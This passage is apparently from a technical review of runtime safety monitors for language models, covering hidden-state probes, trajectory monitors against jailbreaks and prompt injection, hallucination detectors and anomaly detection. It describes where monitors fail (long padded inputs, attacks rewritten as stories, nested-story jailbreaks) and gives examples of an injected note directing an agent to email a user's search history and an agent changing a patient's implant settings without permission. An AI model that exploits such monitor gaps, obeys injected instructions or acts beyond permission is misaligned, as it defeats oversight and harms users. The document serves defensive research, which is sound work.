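They reported 97% accuracy in using these measures to detect adversarial inputs, which are images or recordings with small changes chosen to make a network fail. But a grid becomes unmanageable as dimensions are added. With ten intervals per dimension, a grid has 1,000 cells in three dimensions and 10⁶⁴ in 64 dimensions, where nearly all the cells would stay empty.

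### TrajGuard: drift toward a harmful region

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model answers it despite its safety training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that at the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model's hidden states often lie among those for harmless prompts. As the model writes the harmful answer, they move toward the states for openly harmful requests. This shift took more than 37 tokens on average in Llama-2-7B but happened almost immediately in Vicuna-7B.

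To define the two regions, the team ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model. They selected eight layers, reduced each layer's states to 64 principal components, and calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of the harmless states and of the harmful ones. The distance from a state z to a region is then

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a state is from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. At each token, the monitor goes through five steps:

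1. In each layer, subtract the distance to the harmful region from the distance to the harmless one, so that a higher score means more risk.
2. Average each layer's scores over the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values.
3. Average the results over the eight layers.
4. Update a running score by adding 20% of this average to 80% of the previous running score.
5. Raise an alarm if the running score has been above a threshold for three tokens in a row.

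For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the average from step 3 jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The running score rises through 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67 and 0.74. It first exceeds the threshold at the fourth token, so the alarm comes at the sixth.

The alarm only pauses the model. A language model then reads the prompt and the unfinished reply and judges whether the reply is safe. In the main experiments, the judge was the monitored model with a special prompt. Generation stops if the judge finds the reply unsafe; otherwise, the running score returns to zero and generation continues.

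Liu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against 12 types of attack. With TrajGuard, about 5% of attacks succeeded, hence the reported average defence rate of 95%. Without any defence, about 65% succeeded, so roughly a third would have failed anyway. The strongest competitor was Qwen3Guard, a guard model (a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe). It reduced the success rate to 8%, even though it read only the prompts.

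The system usually stopped an attack after 18 to 33 tokens. Against DeepInception, which hides the request in nested stories, it took about 86, and by then the model may already have written something useful to the attacker.

### What the judge contributes

The low rate of false alarms depends on the judge. On harmless prompts to Vicuna-7B, the hidden-state monitor alone added 18.4 percentage points to the false-positive rate. With the judge, the system added only 1.0. (On the harder of the two sets of harmless prompts it added 1.5, on top of the 37% that the model already had without a monitor, presumably from its own refusals.)

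Calling the judge every 40 tokens, without monitoring hidden states, also added only 1.0 percentage point. But it delayed each reply by an average of 750 milliseconds, compared with 190 for the full system. The hidden-state monitor is therefore useful mainly because it reduces the number of calls to the judge. The monitor's calculations added 0.8 milliseconds per reply, so nearly all of the system's reported overhead of 5.2 milliseconds per token comes from the judge.

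The judge also limits how many attacks the system catches. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other examples of the two hardest attacks, DeepInception's success rate on Mistral-7B fell from 19% to 6%. The hidden-state monitor had not changed, so it must have already flagged many of these attacks, which the original judge then classified as harmless.

TrajGuard makes little use of the order of states. Shuffling the eight scores in a window would not change their average, and no step measures the direction the state is moving. With a window of twelve tokens instead of eight, fewer attacks succeeded (3% rather than 5%) and TrajGuard added fewer false positives (1.3 points rather than 1.5), as we would expect if the benefit came from averaging out noise. Requiring three high scores in a row instead of one reduced the false positives it added from 8.9 to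 1.5 points, but more attacks succeeded (5% rather than 2%). Liu and colleagues did not test a static probe or an average over the whole reply, so their results don't show that the drift itself carries extra information.

### AERIC: predicting harm that has not appeared yet

A polite reply can gradually turn into dangerous medical advice without containing an obviously harmful phrase. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor for such cases that reads hidden states the model has already computed. It uses one layer, reduces the state to 128 numbers, and combines three linear scores:

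g = f − αc + βr

The score f predicts whether harmful text will begin within the next 16 tokens. Its training data mark where the harm starts. If the harm starts at token 50, for example, the state at token 40 counts as a warning but the state at token 20 does not. The score c measures evidence that the reply is supportive or cautious, which keeps the monitor from reacting to every emotional conversation. The score r measures how far the state has moved from a summary of the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies. The constants α and β set the weights. The three scores need only 387 trained parameters in total.

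The monitor then smooths g by adding 30% of the new value to 70% of the previous smoothed score, so the last eight tokens account for about 94% of the current score.

The main results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 being chance. Using hidden states from Qwen3-8B, AERIC reached 0.714 on a conversation dataset and 0.858 on an advice dataset. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model that checks text as it arrives, reached 0.683 and 0.822. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage is modest. These results use the final score of each completed reply, so they do not test early warning.

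Removing the parts one by one gives a better idea of what the forecast is worth:

| Scores used | Conversations | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Coming harm only | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| Coming harm and supportive text | 0.699 | 0.843 |
| All three | 0.714 | 0.858 |

On its own, the forecast only matched the guard model on conversations and did much worse on advice. The largest gain came from recognizing supportive text, which requires no prediction. The amount of smoothing hardly mattered, since raising the newest token's weight from 10% to 70% lowered AUROC by 0.01 on conversations and by less on advice. *AERIC* doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary harmful-or-harmless probe on the same states, which would show whether training on future harm was worthwhile.

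A separate test measured how soon the monitor raised an alarm on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection. The model had instructions to answer without refusing. AERIC raised an alarm within 8 tokens on 57.5% of the requests, when the state still mainly reflected the request, and within 64 tokens on 64.4%. Qwen3Guard-Stream raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 10.6%. The comparison could favour AERIC, because its threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless calibration replies, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its built-in threshold.

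### TACIT: scoring an agent before it finishes

For an AI agent, a trajectory usually means the record of the user's messages, the agent's calls to tools such as email, and the results. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Its monitor, TACIT, gives the record to a separate language model and trains a classifier on that model's hidden states, without using the agent's own hidden states.

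Jiao and Anderson first checked whether guard models' hidden states contain information that is missing from their outputs. In one test, they compared pairs of records that were identical except that one no longer explained a tool's inputs. For example, a login tool's "username" and "password" became "u" and "p", so the agent was sending a password to a poorly specified tool. The outputs of three guard models identified the unsafe record no better than chance. A single direction in the hidden states ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in the guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the same change was made to a tool the agent never used, accuracy was near chance in the one model for which they report this control.

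The basic version of TACIT reads one layer and joins the last token's state to the average state over all tokens. It does not follow states in order, but it can still detect problems that depend on order because each state already summarizes the tokens before it. This complicates the case for analyzing dynamics in transformers generally, since a static probe may get the relevant history from a single state.

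Across six collections of agent records, the basic classifier had an average macro-F1 score of 80.7, more elaborate versions reached 86.2, and the best guard model reached 62.3. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. These scores are for complete records, and the harm may already be done by the time a record is complete.

Jiao and Anderson show how TACIT scores unfinished records in two worked examples. In one, a user asks an agent to find a note, and the note contains an instruction to email the user's search history to an outside address. The score is 0.31 after the user's request and 0.98 once the agent searches for the note, well before it sends the email. In the other, a patient asks an agent to optimize the settings of a neural implant, and the agent later changes them without permission. The score is already 0.81 after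 the patient's request.

With TACIT's threshold of 0.5, a monitor would have stopped the second agent before it acted. The same request could also have led to a refusal or a harmless suggestion. Jiao and Anderson acknowledge that the difficulty is to avoid stopping an agent that was about to act correctly. Both examples end badly, so they give no indication of how often a monitor would make that mistake.

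### How much delay the monitors add

The reported delays are short enough for most uses:

| System | Added or total delay |
|---|---|
| AERIC | at least 0.4 milliseconds per token |
| TrajGuard, including its judge | 5.2 milliseconds per token |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | at least 14 milliseconds per token |
| TACIT | 40 milliseconds per verdict |

The figures for AERIC and Qwen3Guard-Stream are calculated from the total delays in *AERIC*, assuming that each reply reached the 64-token limit. In that test, AERIC slowed generation by 2.3% and Qwen3Guard-Stream slowed it by 79%. The other figures come from different models and set-ups, so only large differences are meaningful. An agent's tool calls often take longer than 40 milliseconds, so TACIT could check the record before each one.

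### Movement as a sign of correct reasoning

Other researchers use the movement of hidden states to predict whether a model's answer is correct. In 2024 Yiming Wang and colleagues averaged each layer's states over an answer and measured how the length and direction of this average changed from layer to layer. Their method needs no labelled examples.

In 2025, Martina Vilas and colleagues instead followed how a model's state changes over tokens. They measured how far the state ended up from its starting point, how much distance it covered on the way, and how directly its steps led toward the final state. For example, a state that is a single number covers a distance of 3 if it goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3, but 5 if it goes through 0, 2, 1 and 3. The distance covered therefore depends on the order of the states, unlike TrajGuard's windowed average.

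Vilas and colleagues report that their measures predicted correct answers better than changes between layers or the model's confidence in its output. Using the measures to choose among several attempts took up to 70% fewer generated tokens than a majority vote. These results are the best evidence here that tracking how hidden states move from token to token is useful. However, neither comparison included a probe trained on the same states, and a wandering path might only indicate a hard question.

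### One matrix for accurate text and one for false text

The monitors that use dynamics most explicitly fit a rule that predicts the next state from the current one. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) does this with dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a single matrix that maps each state to the next. The method fits one matrix to accurate text and another to false text, then checks which predicts a new text better.

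Their states are not the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. They run the finished text through a separate embedding model, which turns each token into a vector. They keep 500 principal components and add products of some of them so that the matrix can capture certain nonlinear effects. The score is

ΔE = √(Σ ε_false²) − √(Σ ε_accurate²)

where ε_false and ε_accurate are the two matrices' prediction errors at each token. A low score means that the text is probably false.

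For example, suppose the state is a single number, the rule for accurate text multiplies it by 0.9, and the rule for false text multiplies it by 0.5. If the state goes through 1, 0.8 and 0.7, the rule for accurate text predicts 0.9 and 0.72, and the rule for false text predicts 0.5 and 0.4. The square root of the summed squared errors is about 0.10 for the first rule and 0.42 for the second. The score is the difference, 0.32, so the detector treats the text as accurate.

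On HaluEval, a collection of accurate and false summaries, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) ranged from 80% to 99%, depending on the embedding model. On two other collections, it ranged from 63% to 69%. HaluEval's accurate summaries come from an existing dataset, while ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so the detector may have scored higher there partly by detecting differences in writing style. Wilson and Akrout also chose the threshold that maximized each reported score, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

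The highest accuracy, 99.3%, came from an embedding model modified so that each token's vector also reflects the tokens after it. A runtime monitor could not use this version as it stands, because the later tokens don't exist yet. With the smallest embedding model, accuracy was 80% on all summaries and 92.5% on those with at least 150 tokens, so a warning early in generation would be less reliable.

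These results do not establish that the order of the vectors matters. Like Kayal and Dashti's fingerprints, the two matrices may reflect where the vectors lie rather than how they move. Wilson and Akrout argue against a static explanation by showing that the two classes overlap along the two main components. But the detector uses 500 components, and they did not train a static classifier on those. That test would take little compute, as would shuffling the vectors within each text, refitting the matrices and measuring how much accuracy falls.

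### When the order of states has to matter

In theory, the order of hidden states can matter a great deal. *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation* (Akrout and Wilson, 2026) shows that two stable linear systems with random noise can produce nearly the same distribution of individual states and still change very differently over time.

Take the rules

h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) + noise

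h(t+1) = −0.9h(t) + noise

where the noise has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.19. In the long run, both systems produce values with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A classifier that sees one value at a time can only guess which system produced it. But the first system tends to keep its sign and the second tends to reverse it, so a few successive values are usually enough to tell them apart.

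Akrout and Wilson measure this difference by

δ² = E‖(A₁ − A₂)h‖²

which is the average squared distance between the two rules' predictions. (Their formula counts only the original components, not the added products.) In the example it is 1.8² × 1 = 3.24, large compared with the noise. They prove that the error of a classifier based on prediction errors falls exponentially with the number of tokens. Each further tenfold reduction in error therefore takes about the same number of extra tokens.

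The theorem shows that a static classifier can fail where a dynamical one succeeds, but it does not show that accurate and false text differ in this way. It also assumes that one fixed linear rule describes all text of a given kind, with normally distributed errors. In practice, each vector from an embedding model contains information about other tokens, so a static classifier has more information than it does in the example.

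### A version for unsafe replies

Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, adapt the method to detect unsafe conversations. They fit one matrix each for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe replies and unsafe replies, then combine the prediction errors for the prompt and the reply.

On the Aegis 2.0 dataset, the method's best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 77.0, for replies of at least 150 tokens. A fine-tuned guard model scored higher, though the paper gives its score as 86.8 in one passage and 80.8 in another. When replies of any length were included, adding the prompt raised the method's score by 1.7 points with one embedding model and lowered it by 1.0 with another.

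Akrout and colleagues include the prompt to catch cases where a prompt and a reply are harmless separately but unsafe together, such as an unauthorized refund in response to a question about a missing package. Their formula seems poorly suited to this. It adds the squared errors for the prompt to those for the reply, so if the safe matrices predict each part better, they also predict the combination better, and a detector with a threshold of zero would classify the conversation as safe. The detector could catch the refund only if the embedding of the reply already reflected the prompt, in which case a static classifier might catch it too.

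## How reliable such monitors are in use

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from static probes, which Google already runs on Gemini. This evidence also applies to monitors that follow a trajectory, because both kinds learn from one collection of text and then have to work on another.

### How a probe is trained

To train a probe, a developer runs the model on texts with known labels, harmful or harmless, and saves the hidden state at every token from one layer. The simplest probe scores each state and averages the scores:

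s = b + (1/n) Σ w · h(j)

Here h(j) is the state at token j, n is the number of tokens, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns s into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until harmful texts get probabilities near 1 and harmless texts near 0. The developer then uses separate examples to choose the alarm threshold.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes that recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads the same prompt. Their main error measure penalizes false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. On this measure, the probe they selected had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite.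 (The paper says in places that its probes outperform the language models, but in its main table Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower errors than every probe.)

### Inputs much longer than the training examples

The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code to lengths of up to about a million tokens. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

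Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the average token score is above 0, and a prompt contains ten harmful tokens that score 4 each, while every other token scores −1. The monitor detects the attack if the prompt has 20 tokens, because the average is 1.5, but misses it if the prompt has 1,000 tokens, because the average is −0.95.

Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but the longer a text is, the more likely it is that some harmless token will score high by accident. One probe picked out the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns. It missed 0.4% of long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of long harmless prompts. A version with 20 patterns missed no attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of the harmless prompts.

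The selected probe is a compromise that takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. In the example, that average is 4 regardless of the prompt's length. The probe missed 3% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training a different probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

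Other changes in the input remained a problem. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash. No probe was best on every kind of text. Kramár and colleagues tested only inputs, so their results don't show whether a probe would raise an alarm at the right moment during a reply.

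### Spending more computation on hard cases

A developer can combine a probe with a language model by accepting the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sending the remaining cases to the language model. One version of this made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, do something similar without a second language model. They add terms to the linear probe's score s:

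s + Σ λ_r (u_r · z)² + Σ μ_r (v_r · z)³ + …

where z is the average hidden state and training sets the other quantities. The squared terms contain products of two units, so they can respond to a combination. For example, "kill" and "child" are both ordinary words in a programming manual, where a "child" is a type of process, and a linear probe can only add up their separate contributions. Training fits one term at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, so the score is usable after any number of terms.

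The monitor stops once its estimate of the probability that a prompt is harmful is low or high enough. If the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.8, it stops after a linear score of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. A score of 0.5 gives 0.62, so the monitor computes the next term. If that term is −2.5, the total is −2, the probability is 0.12, and the monitor accepts the prompt as harmless.

In tests on four models with up to 30 billion parameters, the extra terms improved accuracy over a linear probe by up to 10% for some models and categories of harm. Stopping early performed about as well as computing every term and used only slightly more parameters on average than the linear probe.

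Both methods rely on the first probe being uncertain when it is wrong. If it confidently accepts an attack, the later checks never run. The polynomial probe also averages the hidden states over the prompt, so its extra terms may not prevent dilution in long inputs.

### Detecting an attack without predicting the action

An AI agent that reads email may come across a message with instructions to forward private files to a stranger. This is called a prompt injection, and it does harm only if the agent obeys. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, tested whether probes can distinguish an agent that has only read an injection from one that is about to act on it.

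The main test used 280 runs of Qwen2.5-7B on office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents that read untrusted content. There was no attack in 40 runs. The agent read an injection but did nothing unsafe in 99, and it chose an unsafe tool in 141. The first probe was trained to separate the 141 unsafe runs from all the others. It perfectly distinguished the 99 safe runs with an attack from the 40 without one (AUROC 1.00), but among runs with an attack, its AUROC for picking out the unsafe ones was only 0.63.

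This probe flagged all 141 unsafe runs before the agent acted, but it also flagged all 99 runs in which the agent ignored the attack.

The training examples explain much of this. None of the runs without an attack were unsafe, so the presence of an attack was a useful clue, and the probe learned to rely on it. Sinha then trained probes only on runs with an attack, where that clue is useless:

| Classifier | Training examples | AUROC for unsafe action |
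|---|---|---|
| Original type of probe | All runs | 0.629 (0.672 without the action step) |
| Original type of probe | Runs with an attack | 0.763 |
| Logistic probe | Runs with an attack | 0.853 |
| Text classifier | Runs with an attack | 0.855 |

The improvement from 0.63 to 0.85 therefore comes from both better training examples and a better type of probe. The last three classifiers used only information from before the action. The text classifier, which counts words and pairs of words in what the agent has read, did as well as the best probe. The logistic probe also did poorly on attacks with different wording, with an AUROC of only 0.57.

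The result was different for another model, Mistral-7B. A probe trained on all the runs predicted unsafe actions fairly well (0.84) but tended to rank runs without an attack above safe runs with an attack. What a probe learns from mixed examples seems to depend on the model and the proportions of the mix.

Monitors that read text can also detect the presence of an attack rather than whether the agent obeyed it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared runs in which the agent obeyed an injected instruction with runs in which it refused. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation scored 0.52, little better than chance, because both kinds of run contained the attack. Monitors that assessed the agent's own actions scored 0.99.

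A trajectory monitor could also mistake the presence of an injection for an agent's intention to obey it. TACIT's score jumped when an agent looked up a note containing an injection, but the jump may have reflected only the injection itself. Testing the monitor on agents that read an injection and ignored it would help show which of the two the score reflects.

### What a good score says about an alarm

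AUROC summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to choose one, usually one that gives few false alarms. If every harmful case scores higher than 92 of 100 harmless cases and lower than the other eight, the AUROC is 0.92. But if the operator can tolerate only five false alarms among those 100 cases, the threshold has to be above the score of every harmful case, and the monitor catches none of them.

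*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts in AgentDojo. But with its threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once in ten attempts.

Thresholds can also fail to carry over to new cases. For two other monitors, Gao set thresholds to allow 10% false alarms, but the rates in the test were 19% and 20%. If the test cases had resembled those used to set the thresholds, the chance of a rate of 19% or more would have been below 0.2%. However, the test was small, and Gao labels the evidence insufficient because it included only 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the number required in advance.

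Results were better for recognizing high-stakes conversations, where adding hidden states to a text classifier raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% threshold.

Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A runtime monitor may make a thousand checks during one reply. Because successive hidden states are similar, the risk of at least one false alarm grows more slowly than it would if the checks were independent. The developer still has to measure the false alarm rate per conversation, since it could be high even if the rate per token is low.

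Gao also points out that a model computes its hidden states from its input, so a powerful enough text classifier with the same information could in principle match any probe. The same applies to a monitor that uses the trajectory of hidden states. Reading hidden states still has a practical advantage, because the model has already done much of the computation.

### When harmful conversations are rare

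Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful conversations and has a false-positive rate of 1.5% raises 95 true alarms and about 150,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,600 is correct. On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in benchmarks built to study it. They therefore report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, a measure that doesn't depend on the proportion of harmful cases. Their limit of 10% would still allow a million false alarms in this example.

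For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the rate below α, Gao's method needs at least

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

independent harmless cases. That is 59 for a rate of 5%, but about 315,000 for the rate required here.

A second check can reduce the alarms to a number that people can review. Suppose a language model reads only the conversations that the first monitor flags, and confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 85 true alarms and 1,500 false ones remain. The language model reads only 1.5% of all conversations, but it can't catch the five harmful ones that the first monitor missed.

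The 1% is probably too low, because harmless conversations that confuse a probe may also confuse a language model. In Google DeepMind's tests, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity. If the second check wrongly confirmed 10% of the false alarms, 15,000 would remain.

The first monitor can also be made more precise. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors trained on broad collections of misuse cause many false alarms. A hate-speech detector, for example, may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. They train a classifier to recognize narrower activities in the hidden states, such as writing content for a user or telling someone to click a link, and combine its detections using logical rules. A phishing rule might require both of these activities before raising an alarm. Such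 rules are easier to inspect than a single score, but someone still has to anticipate each kind of misuse.

### Alarms for behaviour nobody has labelled

Mechanistic anomaly detection needs no examples of harmful behaviour. The developer records the model's internal activity on trusted examples, and the detector raises an alarm when later activity differs too much from this record.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They had trained these models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, but to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another. For each task, the researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could recognize the shortcut on hard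 questions with names not used in the detectors' training.

One simple detector measured the Mahalanobis distance between a new hidden state and the trusted ones, as TrajGuard does with its two regions. Others measured, for example, how much each part of the network affected the answer. The best average AUROC was 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. Both figures come from a detector that also used the unlabelled test data, which a monitor would not have the first time a problem occurred. Detectors that used only trusted data did somewhat worse, and no detector worked for every model and task.

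The Mistral detector did nearly as well when the shortcut gave the same answer as correct reasoning (0.93) as when the answers differed (0.96). When the answers matched, checking the answer alone could not have distinguished the shortcut from correct reasoning. A detector of unusual mechanisms should be able to make this distinction, but this one may have been partly detecting the type of name. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the test with only one name of each type, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors were relying on the names.

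Dynamical analysis could extend this method to detect unfamiliar movements between familiar states. The monitor would use a surrogate model fitted to trusted trajectories and raise an alarm when the model's prediction error is large. Johnston and colleagues' detectors did not track the state from token to token, so their results do not show how well this would work.

The main objection is that harmless conversations may also produce unfamiliar activity, for example if they are in a rare language or about new software. If one in a thousand harmless conversations did this, the service with 10 million conversations would get 10,000 false alarms. Conversely, an attacker's request for help with code may use the same mechanisms as an ordinary programmer's and so produce familiar activity. Any harmful behaviour already present in the trusted examples would also count as normal.

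These detectors are therefore better suited to choosing conversations for further checks than to stopping a model automatically. Johnston and colleagues likewise think that the method may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests.

### When the model changes

A monitored model or its users may adapt to the monitor, so the detection rate measured before deployment may not last. Updates to the model by its developer can also make the monitor out of date.

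Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes again. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and prompts that the model should refuse. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop:

| Update | Share of tests with a large drop |
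|---|---|
| Storing numbers at lower precision (three kinds of method) | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuning through small added matrices (LoRA) | 43% |
| The same kind of fine-tuning on a lower-precision model (QLoRA) | 54% |

After fine-tuning of either kind, about 14% of the tests gave an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considers too low for a usable probe. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, but only 8% of tests of probes for prompts the model should refuse.

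New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. For example, if a probe reads the first coordinate of a state and an update moves the relevant information to the second, the probe stops working even though the information remains. In a smaller set of tests, Duan found that realigning the hidden states, without new labels, repaired all 111 failures that needed repair. These results are encouraging, but both models are small, and a larger update could do more than move information.

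A catalog of fixed points and modes would face a similar problem. If an update only rotated the state space, the eigenvalues would stay the same, but the directions of the modes and the selection vector would change, and realignment might restore them. If the update instead moved the boundary between two attractors relative to the attractors, a rotation could not correct the catalog. Duan tested only probes that read a single state, so we don't know which kind of change is more common.
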